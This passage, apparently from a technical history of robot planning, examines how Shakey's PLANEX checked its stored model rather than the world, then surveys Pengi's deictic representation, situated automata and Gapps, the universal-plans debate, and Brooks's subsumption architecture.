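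The planning ideas have lasted. Moose, a newer planner, also reasons backward from goals and replaces names with variables. *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, a 2026 blog post named after the 1972 paper, reports that Moose solved more test problems than leading planners, and did so faster.

### Checking the record instead of the room

Fikes and colleagues count a cell of the triangle table as true if its facts are provable from the current model. The link from Shakey's goals to its sensors was weakest here. Suppose again that a colleague has carried box 2 out of the clock room overnight. PLANEX could check `INROOM(BOX2, RCLK)` before each of the five steps and find it provable every time, but the repeated checks would add no evidence because they all use the same old entry. Shakey would discover the error only when it reached for the box, after passing through two doorways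 and completing four steps.

Such robots therefore find errors late, and mainly errors about things they touch or photograph. Rodney Brooks later focused much of his criticism on their dependence on a central model.

The final check in the door-blocking task is weaker still. The goal's kernel contains one formula, which the BLOCK routine writes into the model once the push has ended. PLANEX then scans the bottom row, finds the formula and stops, so the goal test relies on a record written by the routine whose work it is supposed to check.

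The push routines that BLOCK uses check only the position of the box. None of the routines that Nilsson reprints inspects the doorway afterwards or calculates from the positions of the box and the door whether the box blocks the door. The description of BLOCK also doesn't cover what happens if the push stops halfway. Push routines return no error message, so a box stuck in the middle of the room could count as blocking the door unless BLOCK looks up the box's position before it changes the formula.

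SRI's rule that a calling program must check the model for the result it wanted might have prevented this. PLANEX follows the rule when it calls BLOCK, but it tests only for the formula that BLOCK has just written. A better test could have used the measurements of the door and the box, which were already in the model. If a program had derived BLOCKED from them at each scan, the formula would at least have become false whenever the recorded position changed, though it would still have needed a recent picture to be reliable.

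### A box that will not move

The vision program used a similar shortcut for new objects. When it entered BOX3 in the model, it also assumed that the box was pushable, which the SRI group admitted was perhaps optimistic. The camera could be used to measure a box, but not to detect whether it was full of books and too heavy to push.

This mattered for the second task, unblocking DMYSCLK by moving BOX3 away. Suppose BOX3 is really a heavy cabinet. `PUSHABLE(BOX3)` is in the model, so STRIPS can plan the push and PLANEX can start it. The push ends in hard contact, and the low-level routine records where the box is, but none of the routine descriptions mentions deleting PUSHABLE.

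If UNBLOCK leaves the BLOCKED formula unchanged after a failed push, its kernel stays true and PLANEX runs UNBLOCK again. The action routines limit their own repetitions, but the algorithm Fikes printed for PLANEX has no such limit, so Shakey could keep pushing the cabinet indefinitely. If UNBLOCK changes the formula even though the push failed, PLANEX stops and reports that the door is clear.

### While a routine is running

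PLANEX scans its table only after an action routine has returned, and a single step can take a long time. BLOCK, for example, includes a drive across the room and a push in two legs. While a routine runs, it still tests its own conditions between movements, and the touch reflexes can stop the robot. During a push, the routine has to override the whisker reflex because the front whisker is touching the box, but the reaction to hard contact stays on.

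No program checks during a step whether the rest of the plan still makes sense. Suppose a colleague pushes box 2 in front of DPDPCLK while Shakey is crossing the mystery room. The goal is now true, and PLANEX is designed to take advantage of such luck, but it can do so only at the next scan and only if the change is in the model. With no camera on that door, Shakey will continue to the clock room and prepare to push a box that is already in place. SRI could tolerate this in its static test rooms.

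### Conditions that the operators left out

Even a perfect model would have met only one of the two conditions in Fikes's guarantee. The other, that actions have the effects in their descriptions, is hard to meet because an ordinary action can fail for so many reasons that no list of preconditions covers them all. John McCarthy called this the qualification problem.

SRI's descriptions of going through a door illustrate the difficulty. In the 1971 version, the door must be unblocked on both sides but need not be open. Fikes and colleagues' 1972 version requires an open door but doesn't mention obstructions. A robot needs the door to be both open and unblocked, and it also needs a charged battery, a working radio link and nobody standing in the way.

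PLANEX partly avoids this problem. It runs the action, checks for the expected facts, and repeats the step or replans if they are missing, so the programmer needn't foresee why the action failed. This works well for a passing fault such as a slipped wheel, provided that the model is updated to show the failure. It doesn't help when the action's description is wrong. Fikes and colleagues consider an operator whose action consistently fails to produce one of the facts on its add list. The system ought to remove the fact from the list, tighten the preconditions or change the action routine, but they had no algorithm for any of these. They observe that the problem arises only with real robots, because a simulated action does whatever its description specifies.

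In *On the Semantics of STRIPS* (1987), the logician Vladimir Lifschitz set out what a correct description would require. An operator description is sound if three things hold in every situation where its precondition is true:

- The action is possible.
- Everything on the add list is true afterwards.
- Every simple fact that was true before, and is not on the delete list, is still true.

If the initial model is true and all the descriptions are sound, the model will be true after any plan that STRIPS accepts. In the basic version of the result, compound statements such as "box 2 is in this room or that one" must be true in every possible situation. Otherwise an action could make one false without any delete list showing it.

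BLOCK fails Lifschitz's test because its delete list, like that of PUSH, is too short. Suppose that box 2 is blocking DPDPCLK and Shakey then uses it to block DMYSCLK, another door of the clock room. The delete list removes the box's old position and the fact that DMYSCLK is unblocked, but not `BLOCKED(DPDPCLK, RCLK, BOX2)`. The resulting model has one box blocking two doors several feet apart, even though every sensor reading and movement was correct. A programmer could fix this by lengthening the delete list, but the theorem would still not cover cases where a colleague moves the box.

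By 1984, Nilsson thought that newer planners such as NOAH and SIPE, which settle the main steps of a plan before the details, would suit a robot better than STRIPS. He still recommended Shakey's action routines to robot builders because the routines recovered flexibly when an action went wrong.

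## Pengi: describing objects by their relation to the agent

PLANEX could be no more reliable than Shakey's stored model. At MIT, Philip Agre and David Chapman (1987) claimed that their program, Pengi, could carry out complex, seemingly planned activity without an explicit model of the world. Pengi also had no names for objects, such as BOX2 in Shakey's model. Instead, it used the equivalent of "the box I am pushing", which identifies an object by its current relation to the agent and its role in what the agent is doing.

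Pengi plays a video game called Pengo, in which the player steers a penguin among ice cubes while bees try to kill it. A bee can sting the penguin at close range or kick an ice cube at it. The penguin can fight back only by kicking cubes at the bees. Because the bees change direction at random every few seconds, a plan to walk behind a certain cube and kick it at a certain bee usually fails before the penguin reaches the cube. In his doctoral thesis, *The Dynamic Structure of Everyday Life*, Agre (1988) reports that Pengi wins from time to time and plays a little better than he does.

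### Entities and aspects

A conventional program would give each bee a name, such as BEE-34 or BEE-35, and keep a record of it. Agre argues that most such names mark distinctions that don't matter. If your roommate finishes the corn flakes at night and opens a new box, a robot that names every object has to work out that this morning's box is CFB-137 and not CFB-136, even though it would pour from either in the same way.

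Agre's deictic representation uses entities and aspects. An entity is a role that something can play in the agent's activity, such as the-bee-I-am-attacking. An aspect is a condition that involves one or more entities and is true or false at the moment, such as the-bee-I-am-attacking-is-running-away-from-me. Agre calls these descriptions indexical because they depend on who and where the agent is, and functional because they depend on what it is doing. The scheme is therefore also called indexical-functional representation.

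The hyphens show that each phrase is a single label, which the programmers attached to part of the machinery and Pengi cannot split into "bee" and "attacking". Agre cares much less about the phrase than about the causal connection behind it. A label about an empty cup is useful only if the agent keeps track of whether its cup is empty. With such a connection, whatever the agent can do about the-bee-I-am-attacking applies to any bee it attacks, without the program having to fill in a variable.

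### How six markers pick out a bee

Pengi consists mainly of a visual system and a central system that chooses the actions. The central system is a circuit of several hundred logic gates. It has no memory of its own, but results from the visual system remain available for one extra clock cycle.

The visual system has six markers. A marker works like a finger held on a spot in the picture, and it moves with any object under it. About twenty operators place the markers and answer questions about them, such as whether a marker is on a bee, whether two markers line up, or whether the space between two objects is empty. Agre and Chapman took the idea from Shimon Ullman, who had proposed that people judge spatial relations by combining simple operations like these into "visual routines".

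Pengi's vision, however, was simulated. Its visual operators looked up answers in the game's internal data instead of analysing images. Pengi therefore shows what an agent can do with reliable answers about marked objects, but not that a camera could supply those answers. Agre argues that the game's three kinds of object would be easy to tell apart by their colours, shapes and movements, but Shakey's trouble with floor tiles is a reason for some caution about this claim.

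Four markers are enough to attack a bee:

| Marker | What it follows | How it gets there |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | The penguin | An operator finds the penguin at the start, and the marker stays on it |
| 1 | The current bee, which Pengi is attacking or fleeing | It jumps to marker 2 when marker 2 finds a more pressing bee |
| 2 | A moving object near the penguin | It keeps switching from one such object to another |
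| 3 | An ice cube that Pengi might kick | It tries the cubes near the penguin in turn |

"The bee that is chasing me" is thus whatever lies under marker 1 while Pengi is fleeing. Suppose that a bee and an ice cube are in the same row, with the penguin below that row and to the left of both. The attack goes as follows:

1. Marker 2 lands on the bee. This bee is closer to the penguin than the one under marker 1, so marker 1 jumps to it.
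2. Marker 3 lands on the cube, which passes three tests. The space between cube and bee is empty, the cube is not already moving, and the bee is not about to reach the cube first and kick it.
3. The penguin is not in line with the cube, so it moves up.
4. The penguin is in line with the cube, so it runs right, towards it.
5. The penguin is next to the cube, so it kicks.

Pengi contains no such list. Separate circuits produce the last three steps, each with its own condition, and all of them operate on every cycle. If the bee flies out of the row, the conditions for the attack fail and Pengi abandons the attack. If a more dangerous bee turns up, marker 1 moves to that one, and the same circuits deal with the new bee. PLANEX, by contrast, had to wait for an action routine to finish. Agre adds that execution monitoring can show that a plan is going wrong, but not that a different plan would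 now be better.

Pengi's best trick looks even more like a plan. When no cube lines up with a bee, Pengi can kick one cube against another so that the first stops in line with the bee, and then kick it again. Before the first kick, the visual system checks that both paths are clear and that the second cube is placed to stop the first. Pengi doesn't need to remember the first kick to make the second, because it kicks the cube only on the grounds that it now lines up with a bee. Agre compares this to the General Problem Solver's difference reduction, carried out in the world instead of in a simulation. But an agent acting in the world can't take back a bad move, so the programmers must build enough foresight into its tactics.

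Pengi has no formula that represents the goal of winning, or even of killing a bee. Its goal exists only in the programmers' choice of circuits, and current visual results determine which circuits act. Pengi can miss any object that has no marker on it. When the game gets busy, marker 2 may not reach every bee in time, and a bee it hasn't reached can come up behind the penguin and sting it.

### The door-blocking goal without BOX2

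In deictic form, Shakey's goal `BLOCKED(DPDPCLK, RCLK, BOX2)` might become:

`the-box-I-am-pushing-is-in-front-of-the-door-I-am-blocking`

A robot built like Pengi would keep one marker on the box at its push bar and another on the doorway, and a visual operator would compare them. If a colleague dragged the box aside during the push, the comparison would come out false the next time the robot looked. An action routine could not make the goal true by writing it into a model, because the robot would have no model. The same circuit would work for any box and any door, whereas SRI needed parameters and a special program to generalise its plans.

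The name BOX2 is supposed to refer to the same box whatever Shakey is doing, and Shakey's programs have to maintain that link. The description "the box I am pushing" takes much less work to maintain, because contact with the push bar largely determines which box it refers to. But the description no longer refers to anything once the robot backs away.

*Penguins Can Make Cake* (Chapman 1989) shows that a program can be much smaller if it doesn't track which object is which. Chapman was answering a critic of universal plans, which specify an action for every possible situation and so may become impossibly large. His program, Blockhead, copies a stack of lettered blocks. With 45 blocks there are about 10⁵⁶ arrangements, and Blockhead acts correctly in all of them with a central circuit of 152 gates. It keeps one marker on the block to copy next. It finds another block with the same letter, moves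 whatever is on top of that block to the table, adds the block to the new stack, and moves the marker up by one. Blockhead never identifies the blocks it clears away, so their arrangement doesn't matter. Chapman calls it a trivial system that he wrote in a day, and the task suits it well because any block with the right letter will do.

The door-blocking order was different because the person asked for box 2. Shakey started two doorways away, so it could not have had a marker on that box. Pengi never faces this difficulty because it always sees the whole board. A deictic Shakey could search the rooms for a box, but the clock room contained both box 1 and box 2. If it found box 1 first and pushed that to the door, the deictic condition would be true even though Shakey had not carried out the order.

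Agre answers that names don't make it easy to follow one thing among many that look alike. It is nearly impossible, for example, to pick one monster in a video game and keep track of it during play. People mark the objects that matter to them or keep them in a special place. Agre treats proper names as part of natural language, which an agent may also use. He has a point, since Shakey could mix up its boxes even though they had names. But a robot that takes orders about a particular box still needs some lasting link to it, which later work on anchoring tried to provide.

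Tasks with several similar objects pose a different problem. To push three boxes together, as in Fikes's example, the robot must push one, leave it and fetch another. The first box is no longer the one it is pushing, so the programmer must add another role, perhaps the-box-I-have-already-placed, and more roles for longer tasks. Agre accepts this limit and claims that an agent with a body only ever deals with such objects one at a time.

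One object can also fill two roles. Agre once put his coffee mug on a newspaper to keep it in place. When he later lifted the mug to drink, the paper blew away. A deictic Shakey could make the same mistake by blocking one door with a box and then taking that box to block another. Its designer could prevent this by adding an aspect that is true when both roles belong to the same object, but would have to foresee the problem.

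The number of roles can also be a problem. *Pronomes in Behavior Nets* examines a related architecture without variables, where an action with many uses, such as "move to", can require too many separate modules to be practical. Moving to a box to push it and moving to a door to go through it would be two different skills.

### Sonja and the work of following instructions

If names belong to language, an agent of this kind needs a way to connect language to what it sees. Chapman's later program Sonja, the subject of his doctoral thesis (Chapman, 1990), played a video game on its own but could also take short instructions from a person, worded much like those a spectator might give. Sonja still chose its own actions, but the instructions influenced its choices, and it had to find what they referred to in the scene in front of it.

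*Writing and Representation* (Agre, 1988) shows why this is hard even for people. Agre was following a friend's directions to take the middle road at a three-way fork. He could find only two roads, decided that a large driveway must be the third, and then missed a further split. He ended up at the side door of a stranger's garage, where a white Honda like the one in the directions helped persuade him that he was in the right place. He

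 understood the English perfectly but matched the words to the wrong things.

For the same reason, Chapman thinks that instructions can be much simpler than the activity they describe. A competent listener needs them only where the right action isn't obvious. For example, a person could say "use the other one" as Shakey approached the wrong box, and the words would only have to move the marker to the other box. This would not help if the person had left the building before Shakey reached the clock room.

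### Learning where to look

Pengi's programmers decided when each marker should move. Getting an agent to learn this for itself proved much harder. In 1991, Steven Whitehead and Dana Ballard studied the problem with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take. Their simulated agent had to pick up a green block after removing anything on top of it.

An agent that sees only what it has marked can mistake one situation for another, a problem called perceptual aliasing. Suppose the agent is looking at a red block. If the red block is on top of the green one, the agent should pick it up, and if not, it should look for the green block. The view is the same in both cases, so no single response is right for both. Whitehead and Ballard's algorithm tried to avoid such states. Andrew McCallum later gave the agent a short memory instead, so that if it had just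 looked up from the green block, it could tell that the red one was in the way.

In *The Thing That We Tried Didn't Work Very Well* (2002), Finney, Gardiol and colleagues used the same task to compare deictic descriptions with names. One agent saw every block, each identified by an arbitrary name. A "focused" deictic agent saw the details of the block it was looking at, and a "wide" deictic agent saw the details of every marked block. The first test world had a red block and a green block, and the second added a blue block as a distraction.

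| | Named blocks | Focused deictic | Wide deictic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Possible observations, two blocks | about 10 billion | 512 | 4,096 |
| Possible observations, three blocks | about 3 trillion | 512 | 4,096 |
| Available actions | 5, then 6 | 12 | 12 |
| Actions in the best solution | 4 | 9 | 9 |

The researchers expected adding the blue block to give the deictic agents an advantage, because the number of things those agents could observe stayed the same. With a neural network as the learner, the deictic agents had no advantage in the first world and did worse in the second, over as many as five million training steps. A second learning method built a decision tree from recent observations and actions. With this method, the deictic agents improved faster at first, but they stopped improving when the trees reached a size limit and never fully learned the task. The agent with named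 blocks made no progress with the trees.

Exploration caused part of the trouble. The agents took a random action about a tenth of the time, and a random action could move a deictic agent's gaze, so that "pick up" then applied to a different block. Finney and colleagues tested this explanation by changing "pick up" to take the top block of whichever stack the agent was looking at, and by removing the actions that moved markers to the gaze and back. With these changes, the deictic agents learned as fast as the named one in the first world and slightly faster in the second, though neither kind generally found the best solution.

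Memory didn't solve the problem either. Many histories lead to the same situation. For example, the agent might look up from the green block once, or look down and back up before doing so. The tree treated these as different cases and could learn a different response to each, which then required more branches. Some histories leave out what the agent needs. If it was looking at the table and then used the action "look at something red", it may not be able to tell from memory whether the red block is on the green one. The agent gets useful histories by looking around sensibly, but it has to learn how to do that from the histories.

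The agents in these experiments failed at controlling their own attention, which Pengi's programmers had handled by fixing what each marker was for. The results therefore do not show that deictic descriptions are bad for acting. They also come from toy worlds and one family of learning methods, and the researchers doubt that the named version has a future either, because it has to relearn the same thing for each way of naming the blocks.

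### Whether such descriptions are really indexical

One objection to Agre was that ordinary logic could do the same job with an added constant, "I". He replied that logic can express such statements but doesn't explain how an agent keeps track of the things they refer to. In 1995, Yves Lespérance and Hector Levesque published a logic of indexical knowledge and robot action. In it, a robot can know where an object is relative to itself without knowing the absolute position of either, which can be enough to fetch the object. Such a logic helps a designer state what a robot must know before it acts, without requiring more than necessary. Agre's complaint still applies, because the robot's sensors have to supply that knowledge.

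Ruth Millikan objects that descriptions of this kind aren't indexical. The philosopher John Perry and others had argued that action depends on indexical thoughts. If a bear is about to attack me, knowing that it is about to attack the person in the berry patch doesn't help unless I also know that I am that person. In *The Myth of the Essential Indexical*, Millikan agrees that I need a special way of thinking about myself, but she thinks it is special because it is connected to my abilities to act, not because it works like the word "I".

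An indexical sign refers to different things in different contexts, so its user has to work out from the context what it refers to. A postcard that reads "I am leaving for a few days in Rome" is of little use until the reader knows who wrote it. Even then, the reader can't tell from the word "I" where the writer is now. Millikan argues that people's thoughts about themselves involve no such step, because they never have to work out whose thoughts they are having. Often these thoughts don't need to include a sign for the thinker at all. Similarly, a honeybee's dance shows other bees the direction of nectar relative to the hive and the sun, but no part of the dance stands for the hive or the sun.

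Pengi fits her account fairly well. Its circuits act on whichever bee marker 1 is already on, without first interpreting the phrase the-bee-I-am-attacking to work out which bee it means. The phrase looks indexical because the bee under the marker changes during a game, but the "I" appears only in the label, which Agre himself describes as a convenience for the theorist. Philosophers were still debating the general question decades later, in a journal issue titled *Are There Essential Indexicals?* (2022), to which Perry contributed. Agre had a more basic doubt about his own scheme, and wrote in *Writing and Representation* that he wasn't sure entities and aspects should count as representations at all.

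## Situated automata and Gapps: compiling goals into circuits

At SRI, Stanley Rosenschein and Leslie Kaelbling worked out a mathematical definition of what a designer can infer about the world from the state of a machine like Pengi. In their approach, called situated automata, only the designer reasons with symbols. The designer writes facts and goals as formulas, and a compiler turns them into a digital circuit that contains no formulas.

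A situated automaton knows a fact if its state is suitably correlated with the state of its environment, and logic is the designer's language for describing that correlation. Rosenschein (1985), in *Formal Theories Of Knowledge In AI and Robotics*, contrasted this with the usual view, in which a machine knows a fact if it stores a sentence expressing the fact or can derive one from other stored sentences. Shakey knew facts in the usual way.

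### What a state says about the world

Kaelbling and Rosenschein, in *Action and Planning in Embedded Agents* (1990), give the definition. A machine variable *x* carries the information that *p*, in a world state *s*, if *p* is true in every possible world state where *x* has the same value as it has in *s*:

`K(x, p) holds in s  if and only if  p is true in every s′ where x(s′) = x(s)`

In a made-up example, a robot is parked facing a doorway. One sensor switches on when something is in the doorway one foot above the floor, and another does the same at five feet. The designer assumes that the sensors work, that only boxes and people ever enter the doorway, that every box is between one and five feet tall, and that every person is taller than five feet.

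| Low sensor | High sensor | What can be in the doorway | Information carried |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| off | off | Nothing | The doorway is empty |
| on | off | A box | A box is in the doorway |
| on | on | A person, perhaps with a box | A person is in the doorway |
| off | on | No possible case | This reading never occurs |

The robot's state can carry the information that a box is in the doorway without containing a sentence about boxes. It does so when the low sensor is on and the high one is off, because no other possible situation produces that reading.

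The information a reading carries depends on which situations are counted as possible. If a dog also lives in the building, the same reading carries only the information that a box or a dog is in the doorway, even though the sensors and wires haven't changed. If instead box 2 is the only box in the building, the reading carries the information that box 2 is in the doorway. A robot without names can then carry out an order about a particular box, which a deictic Shakey could not reliably do with two boxes in the room.

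The robot's own behaviour also limits which situations can occur, and so affects what information its memory carries. Suppose a one-bit memory switches on when the push bar touches box 2. The bit carries the information that the box is still at the bar only if the robot never backs away without switching the bit off. Kaelbling and Rosenschein note this dependence and suggest keeping such cases rare, so that one can design the perception and action components separately.

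They define goals in terms of information. A fixed top-level condition, *N* for "Nirvana", stands for whatever the agent is ultimately for, and a state has the goal *p* if it carries the information that *p* implies *N*:

`G(x, p) = K(x, p → N)`

Subgoals follow from this definition. If a state has the goal that the door be blocked, and carries the information that a box in front of the door would block it, then it also has the goal that a box be in front of the door. They acknowledge the odd result that a contradiction is always a goal, because it implies everything. The definition is mainly useful for goals that change while the robot runs. They regard a fixed goal as only a specification of the agent's behaviour, so it need not exist anywhere in the robot.

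### Goals to do, achieve and maintain

The compiler for the action component is Gapps, which Kaelbling (1988), in *Goals as Parallel Program Specifications*, describes. It accepts three basic kinds of goal:

- `do(a)`: perform action *a* now.
- `ach(p)`: make *p* true as soon as possible.
- `maint(p)`: if *p* is true, keep it true for as long as possible.

Shakey's formula did not specify how long the door must stay blocked. In Gapps, a programmer can require it to stay blocked by adding a `maint` goal to the `ach` goal.

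The programmer also supplies reduction rules that replace goals with more specific ones. The compiler applies these rules until only `do` goals remain, and produces a list of condition-action pairs. It then turns the list into a description of a circuit that takes input from the perception component and outputs an action within a fixed time on every cycle. SRI used Gapps to write navigation programs for a later mobile robot.

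The door-blocking goal can serve as an illustration. Kaelbling did not compile this goal, and the rules below, in simplified notation, assume that the robot is already in the clock room:

```
(defgoalr (ach (blocked ?door ?box))
  (if (in-front-of ?box ?door)
      (do drive stop)
      (if (ready-to-push ?box ?door)
          (do drive forward)
          (ach (ready-to-push ?box ?door)))))

(defgoalr (ach (ready-to-push ?box ?door))
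  (do drive (towards-far-side ?box ?door)))
```

Compiling `(ach (blocked DPDPCLK BOX2))` takes four steps:

1. The goal matches the first rule, so `?door` becomes DPDPCLK and `?box` becomes BOX2.
2. The outer `if` gives one finished pair, in which the robot stops if the box is in front of the door. The compiler adds "the box is not in front of the door" to the conditions of everything else.
3. The inner `if` splits the remaining cases in the same way.
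4. The `ach` goal that is left matches the second rule, which reduces it to a `do`.

| Condition | Drive command |
| --- | --- |
| Box 2 is in front of the door | Stop |
| Box 2 is not in front of the door, and the robot is in position to push it there | Roll forward |
| Neither is true | Drive towards the far side of box 2 |

The result looks like one of Shakey's action routines, but the circuit evaluates its conditions on every cycle and doesn't record a BLOCKED formula when a push finishes. The signal for the top row's condition is the goal test. If a colleague drags the box away and the signal changes, the robot starts pushing again. The names DPDPCLK and BOX2 are also gone, because the compiler used them to select the right perception circuits. Those circuits must still distinguish box 2 from box 1 and locate box 2 and the door, so the hardest part of the task is now in the perception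 component.

Gapps can pursue several goals at once because an action has a separate field for each thing the robot controls, such as its wheels and its speech. If the robot must also warn anybody nearby, it needs two more pairs, one for speaking and one for staying silent. The compiler combines each of these with each of the three pairs above, giving six, so the robot can talk while it pushes. If two goals need different values in the same field, the combined action is impossible. In Kaelbling's example, an agent has to fetch a hammer and a saw from different rooms, and the ordinary programs for the two goals have no action in common. The programmer has to add a rule for the pair of goals, such as one for fetching the closer tool first and keeping it while going for the other.

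Designers can also rank goals. One of Kaelbling's robots must avoid crashing, get a block into a certain room and, if possible, not bother people. When the block is in a corner where the robot can't push it without touching a wall, the robot asks a person to move it.

Kaelbling reports a proof that compiled programs are correct, but for `ach` (achieve) goals this guarantees little. An action counts as leading to such a goal if the goal could still eventually become true. A robot that drives around the clock room all day meets this definition, because it could still block the door tomorrow. Kaelbling wanted to require progress toward the goal, but found no good way to define progress for every kind of task. Whether the robot blocks the door therefore depends on the programmer's rules.

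Orders typed while the robot is running pose another difficulty, because the compiler has already finished. Kaelbling solves this by compiling a permanent goal of following orders, with a rule for each type of order. For more varied orders, she and Rosenschein suggest that the robot apply reduction rules while it runs. The robot would then be manipulating symbols again, so the division between a designer who reasons and a circuit that only reacts is clearest when the designer knows the goals in advance.

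### A response for every situation

A programmer has to write the rules for Gapps. In *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments* (1987), Marcel Schoppers proposed generating a robot's responses automatically from STRIPS-like descriptions of its actions. A universal plan fixes an action for every possible situation, including one where somebody undoes the robot's work, and the robot carries out different parts of the plan depending on how the environment behaves.

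Kaelbling and Rosenschein show that Gapps can produce such plans too. Their rule works backward from the goal, finding the situations from which one action would achieve it, then those from which two would, up to a fixed number of actions. For stacking block *a* on *b* and *b* on *c* within two moves, the resulting plan has five condition-action pairs and gives no response for arrangements that need more moves. Kaelbling had already judged Schoppers's plans too large for practical use in her 1988 paper.

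Matthew Ginsberg, in *Universal Planning* (1989), turned this worry into a counting argument. Take a robot with *n* on-off sensors and *a* on-off actuators. If every combination of readings can occur, there are 2ⁿ situations, and each of them needs one of 2ᵃ responses. Ginsberg compares the number of possible plans with the number of circuits that have *g* gates:

```
possible universal plans  =  (2^a)^(2^n)
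circuits with g gates     ≤  16^g × (g + n)^(2g + a)
```

The 16 is the number of possible two-input gates, and the other factor is the number of ways to wire them. With five sensors and one actuator, there are about 4.3 billion plans. Each extra sensor squares the number of plans, while each extra gate multiplies the number of circuits by a much smaller factor. To have enough circuits for all the plans, the designer must roughly double the number of gates for each new sensor. Ginsberg concludes that a typical plan needs on the order of 2ⁿ gates.

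Ginsberg concedes that the plans people want may be far from typical, but thinks supporters of universal plans have to show this. Schoppers had argued for universal plans using the example of a baby who keeps knocking over a robot's blocks. Ginsberg replies that if a baby kept moving his first block while he fetched the second, he might carry both together or lock the baby in the bathroom. His choice would depend on many details, including whose baby it was.

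He also anticipates a way for Gapps to avoid this problem. The action circuit can be tiny if the perception component sends a signal that means "take action 1 now", but then the perception component may be doing the planning. Kaelbling and Rosenschein accept something close to this, treating a planner as a perceptual process that discovers that the world is in a state from which certain actions would achieve the goal. The robot can act on simple rules until the planner has an answer.

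### How far the replies succeed

Chapman answered that the count applies to arbitrary functions, and real tasks are not arbitrary. The same argument would imply that vision is impossible, because the number of possible images grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Most of those images never occur, and a program can treat many of the rest alike. Even the two-sensor robot has to deal with only three situations instead of four.

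This means the count doesn't prove impossibility, but it doesn't show that any given task has enough structure. Chapman's evidence was Blockhead, his block-copying program, which solved a harder version of a problem that Ginsberg had chosen. But Blockhead keeps markers on the picture from one action to the next, while a universal plan in Ginsberg's sense has no such memory and depends only on the current readings. Chapman's reply therefore answers the objection for programs like Pengi, which was all he set out to do. He said he wasn't sure whether the criticism of Schoppers's own plans was right.

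In his reply, *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (1989), Schoppers defended those plans as a way of storing responses to classes of situations, so that the robot uses more memory to save time. He accepted that either extreme is undesirable but argued for using more memory. This is a reasonable engineering position, but it gives up much of the original ambition. Ginsberg had never denied that a robot could prepare for all the likely situations, and in *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers* (1989) he distinguished plans that cover every situation from those that store the results of earlier planning for only some.

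Schoppers gave a stronger answer in *Estimating Reaction Plan Size* (1994), which rejects the assumption that sensor readings are independent. A world of *N* blocks has about *N*ᴺ arrangements, but his universal plans grow only as *N*³. Going from nine blocks to eighteen multiplies the number of arrangements by about a hundred trillion and the size of the plan by about eight. He attributes the plan's slow growth to variables that the robot fills in while it runs, so one rule can cover many blocks. This provides the evidence Ginsberg demanded, at least for block stacking.

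The answer does not extend to every task. According to *On the Size of Reactive Plans* (1996), universal plans that always work are trivial to construct if either their size or their running time may grow faster than any polynomial. The plan can then be a huge table in the first case, or a small program that plans afresh at every step in the second. A plan that is both small and fast is harder to construct, and a designer can expect one only for tasks with suitable structure.

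### When the assumption fails

Even a small, fast circuit can respond wrongly if its designer's assumptions are wrong. Suppose the designer of the two-sensor robot assumes there will be no dogs, and wires "low on, high off" to the condition that a box is in front of the door. If a dog then lies down in the doorway, the condition comes on, the drive command changes to "stop", and the robot treats the door as blocked until the dog gets up.

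By the definition, the robot has no false information. A state carries the information that *p* only if *p* is true in every possible situation with that state, and the dog is a counterexample, so the state never carried that information. The mistake is in the designer's list of possible situations. Knowing this helps whoever repairs the robot, but the circuit responds to the signal in the same way whether or not the list is right, and it doesn't state the designer's assumption in a form that a program could check.

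Gapps has one built-in alarm, an error action that the circuit produces when no condition is true. It doesn't help here because a condition is true, though for the wrong reason. A designer could add another alarm for "low off, high on", the reading that should never occur. This would catch a broken low sensor when a person walked through, but it would not catch the dog, which produces a reading the designer expected.

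Memory makes the problem harder. If the robot has to leave the room, the designer might add a bit that stays on after the robot has seen the box in the doorway. The bit carries the information that the box is still there only if nobody can move it while the robot is away. Otherwise it carries only the information that the box was there when the robot last looked, and a circuit that uses it as a goal test will make the same mistake as Shakey. The designer could make the bit switch off after ten minutes, but would then have to assume that nobody moves the box during that time.

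## Brooks's robots: acting without an explicit goal or a central model

A designer using Gapps wrote the goal as a formula, although the finished circuit contained none. Rodney Brooks, who led the mobile robot group at MIT, didn't write a goal formula at all. From the mid-1980s, he and his students built behavior-based robots, in which many simple processes run at once, each linking sensors to motors, without a planner directing them.

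Brooks was reacting to Shakey and two later robots, the Stanford Cart and Hilare in Toulouse. All three sensed the world, built a model of it, made a plan in the model and then acted. Brooks (1991) points out in *Intelligence Without Reason* that they were extremely slow and spent much of their computing time on perception and building the model. He mentions that SRI sometimes tested Shakey against change by having a "gremlin", a person, secretly move a block, usually only once in a run of many hours. Shakey didn't see the block move, and could discover the change later only if it affected the step Shakey was carrying out. Researchers had assumed, at least implicitly, that they could solve the problem for a static world first and then move on to a changing one, but nobody extended any of these three systems that way.

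### Layers that override one another

Brooks (1986) introduced his alternative, the subsumption architecture, in *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot*. He divided the software by what the robot can do rather than by perception, planning and movement. He listed eight levels of competence, from avoiding objects, wandering and exploring to planning changes to the world and reasoning about how objects behave. Blocking a door with a box would need one of the upper levels, but his first robot, Allen, had only the lowest three.

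Each layer is a network of finite-state machines, devices with a fixed set of internal states and rules for moving between them. Brooks added timers, and registers that hold the latest message on each input wire. To add a layer, a designer attaches new wires to the existing ones. The new layer can then suppress a lower machine's input by replacing incoming messages with its own, or inhibit a lower machine's output by blocking outgoing messages.

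Brooks (1990) reports in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* that either effect lasts two clock ticks, or about 0.08 seconds on most of his robots. A higher layer therefore keeps control only while it keeps sending messages. If it stops, the layer below takes over again without any program having to detect the failure first.

Allen had sonar range sensors and odometry, which estimates how far a robot has moved from the turning of its wheels. Its avoid layer treated each sonar echo as a force pushing the robot away:

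```
total push = sum of (1 / distance²) over all echoes,
             each pointing away from its obstacle
```

Suppose a wall is two feet ahead and a chair is four feet to the left. The wall pushes the robot backward with a strength of 1/4, and the chair pushes it to the right with a strength of 1/16, so it moves mostly backward and slightly to the right. If the total push was too weak, the robot stayed where it was. A separate reflex stopped it if something was right in front of it as it moved forward. With only this layer, Allen would sit in the middle of a room until somebody approached, and then hurry away.

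The wander layer picked a random direction about every ten seconds and added it to the push from the obstacles. The combined heading suppressed the one from the avoid layer, but the robot still steered around obstacles because the new heading included their push. The stopping reflex still worked as before.

The explore layer used sonar to find a distant place and set a heading towards it. This heading suppressed the random one, and Allen again added the push from the obstacles. Allen therefore often moved in a different direction from the one the explore layer had set, so the layer used odometry to measure where the robot had gone and adjusted the heading.

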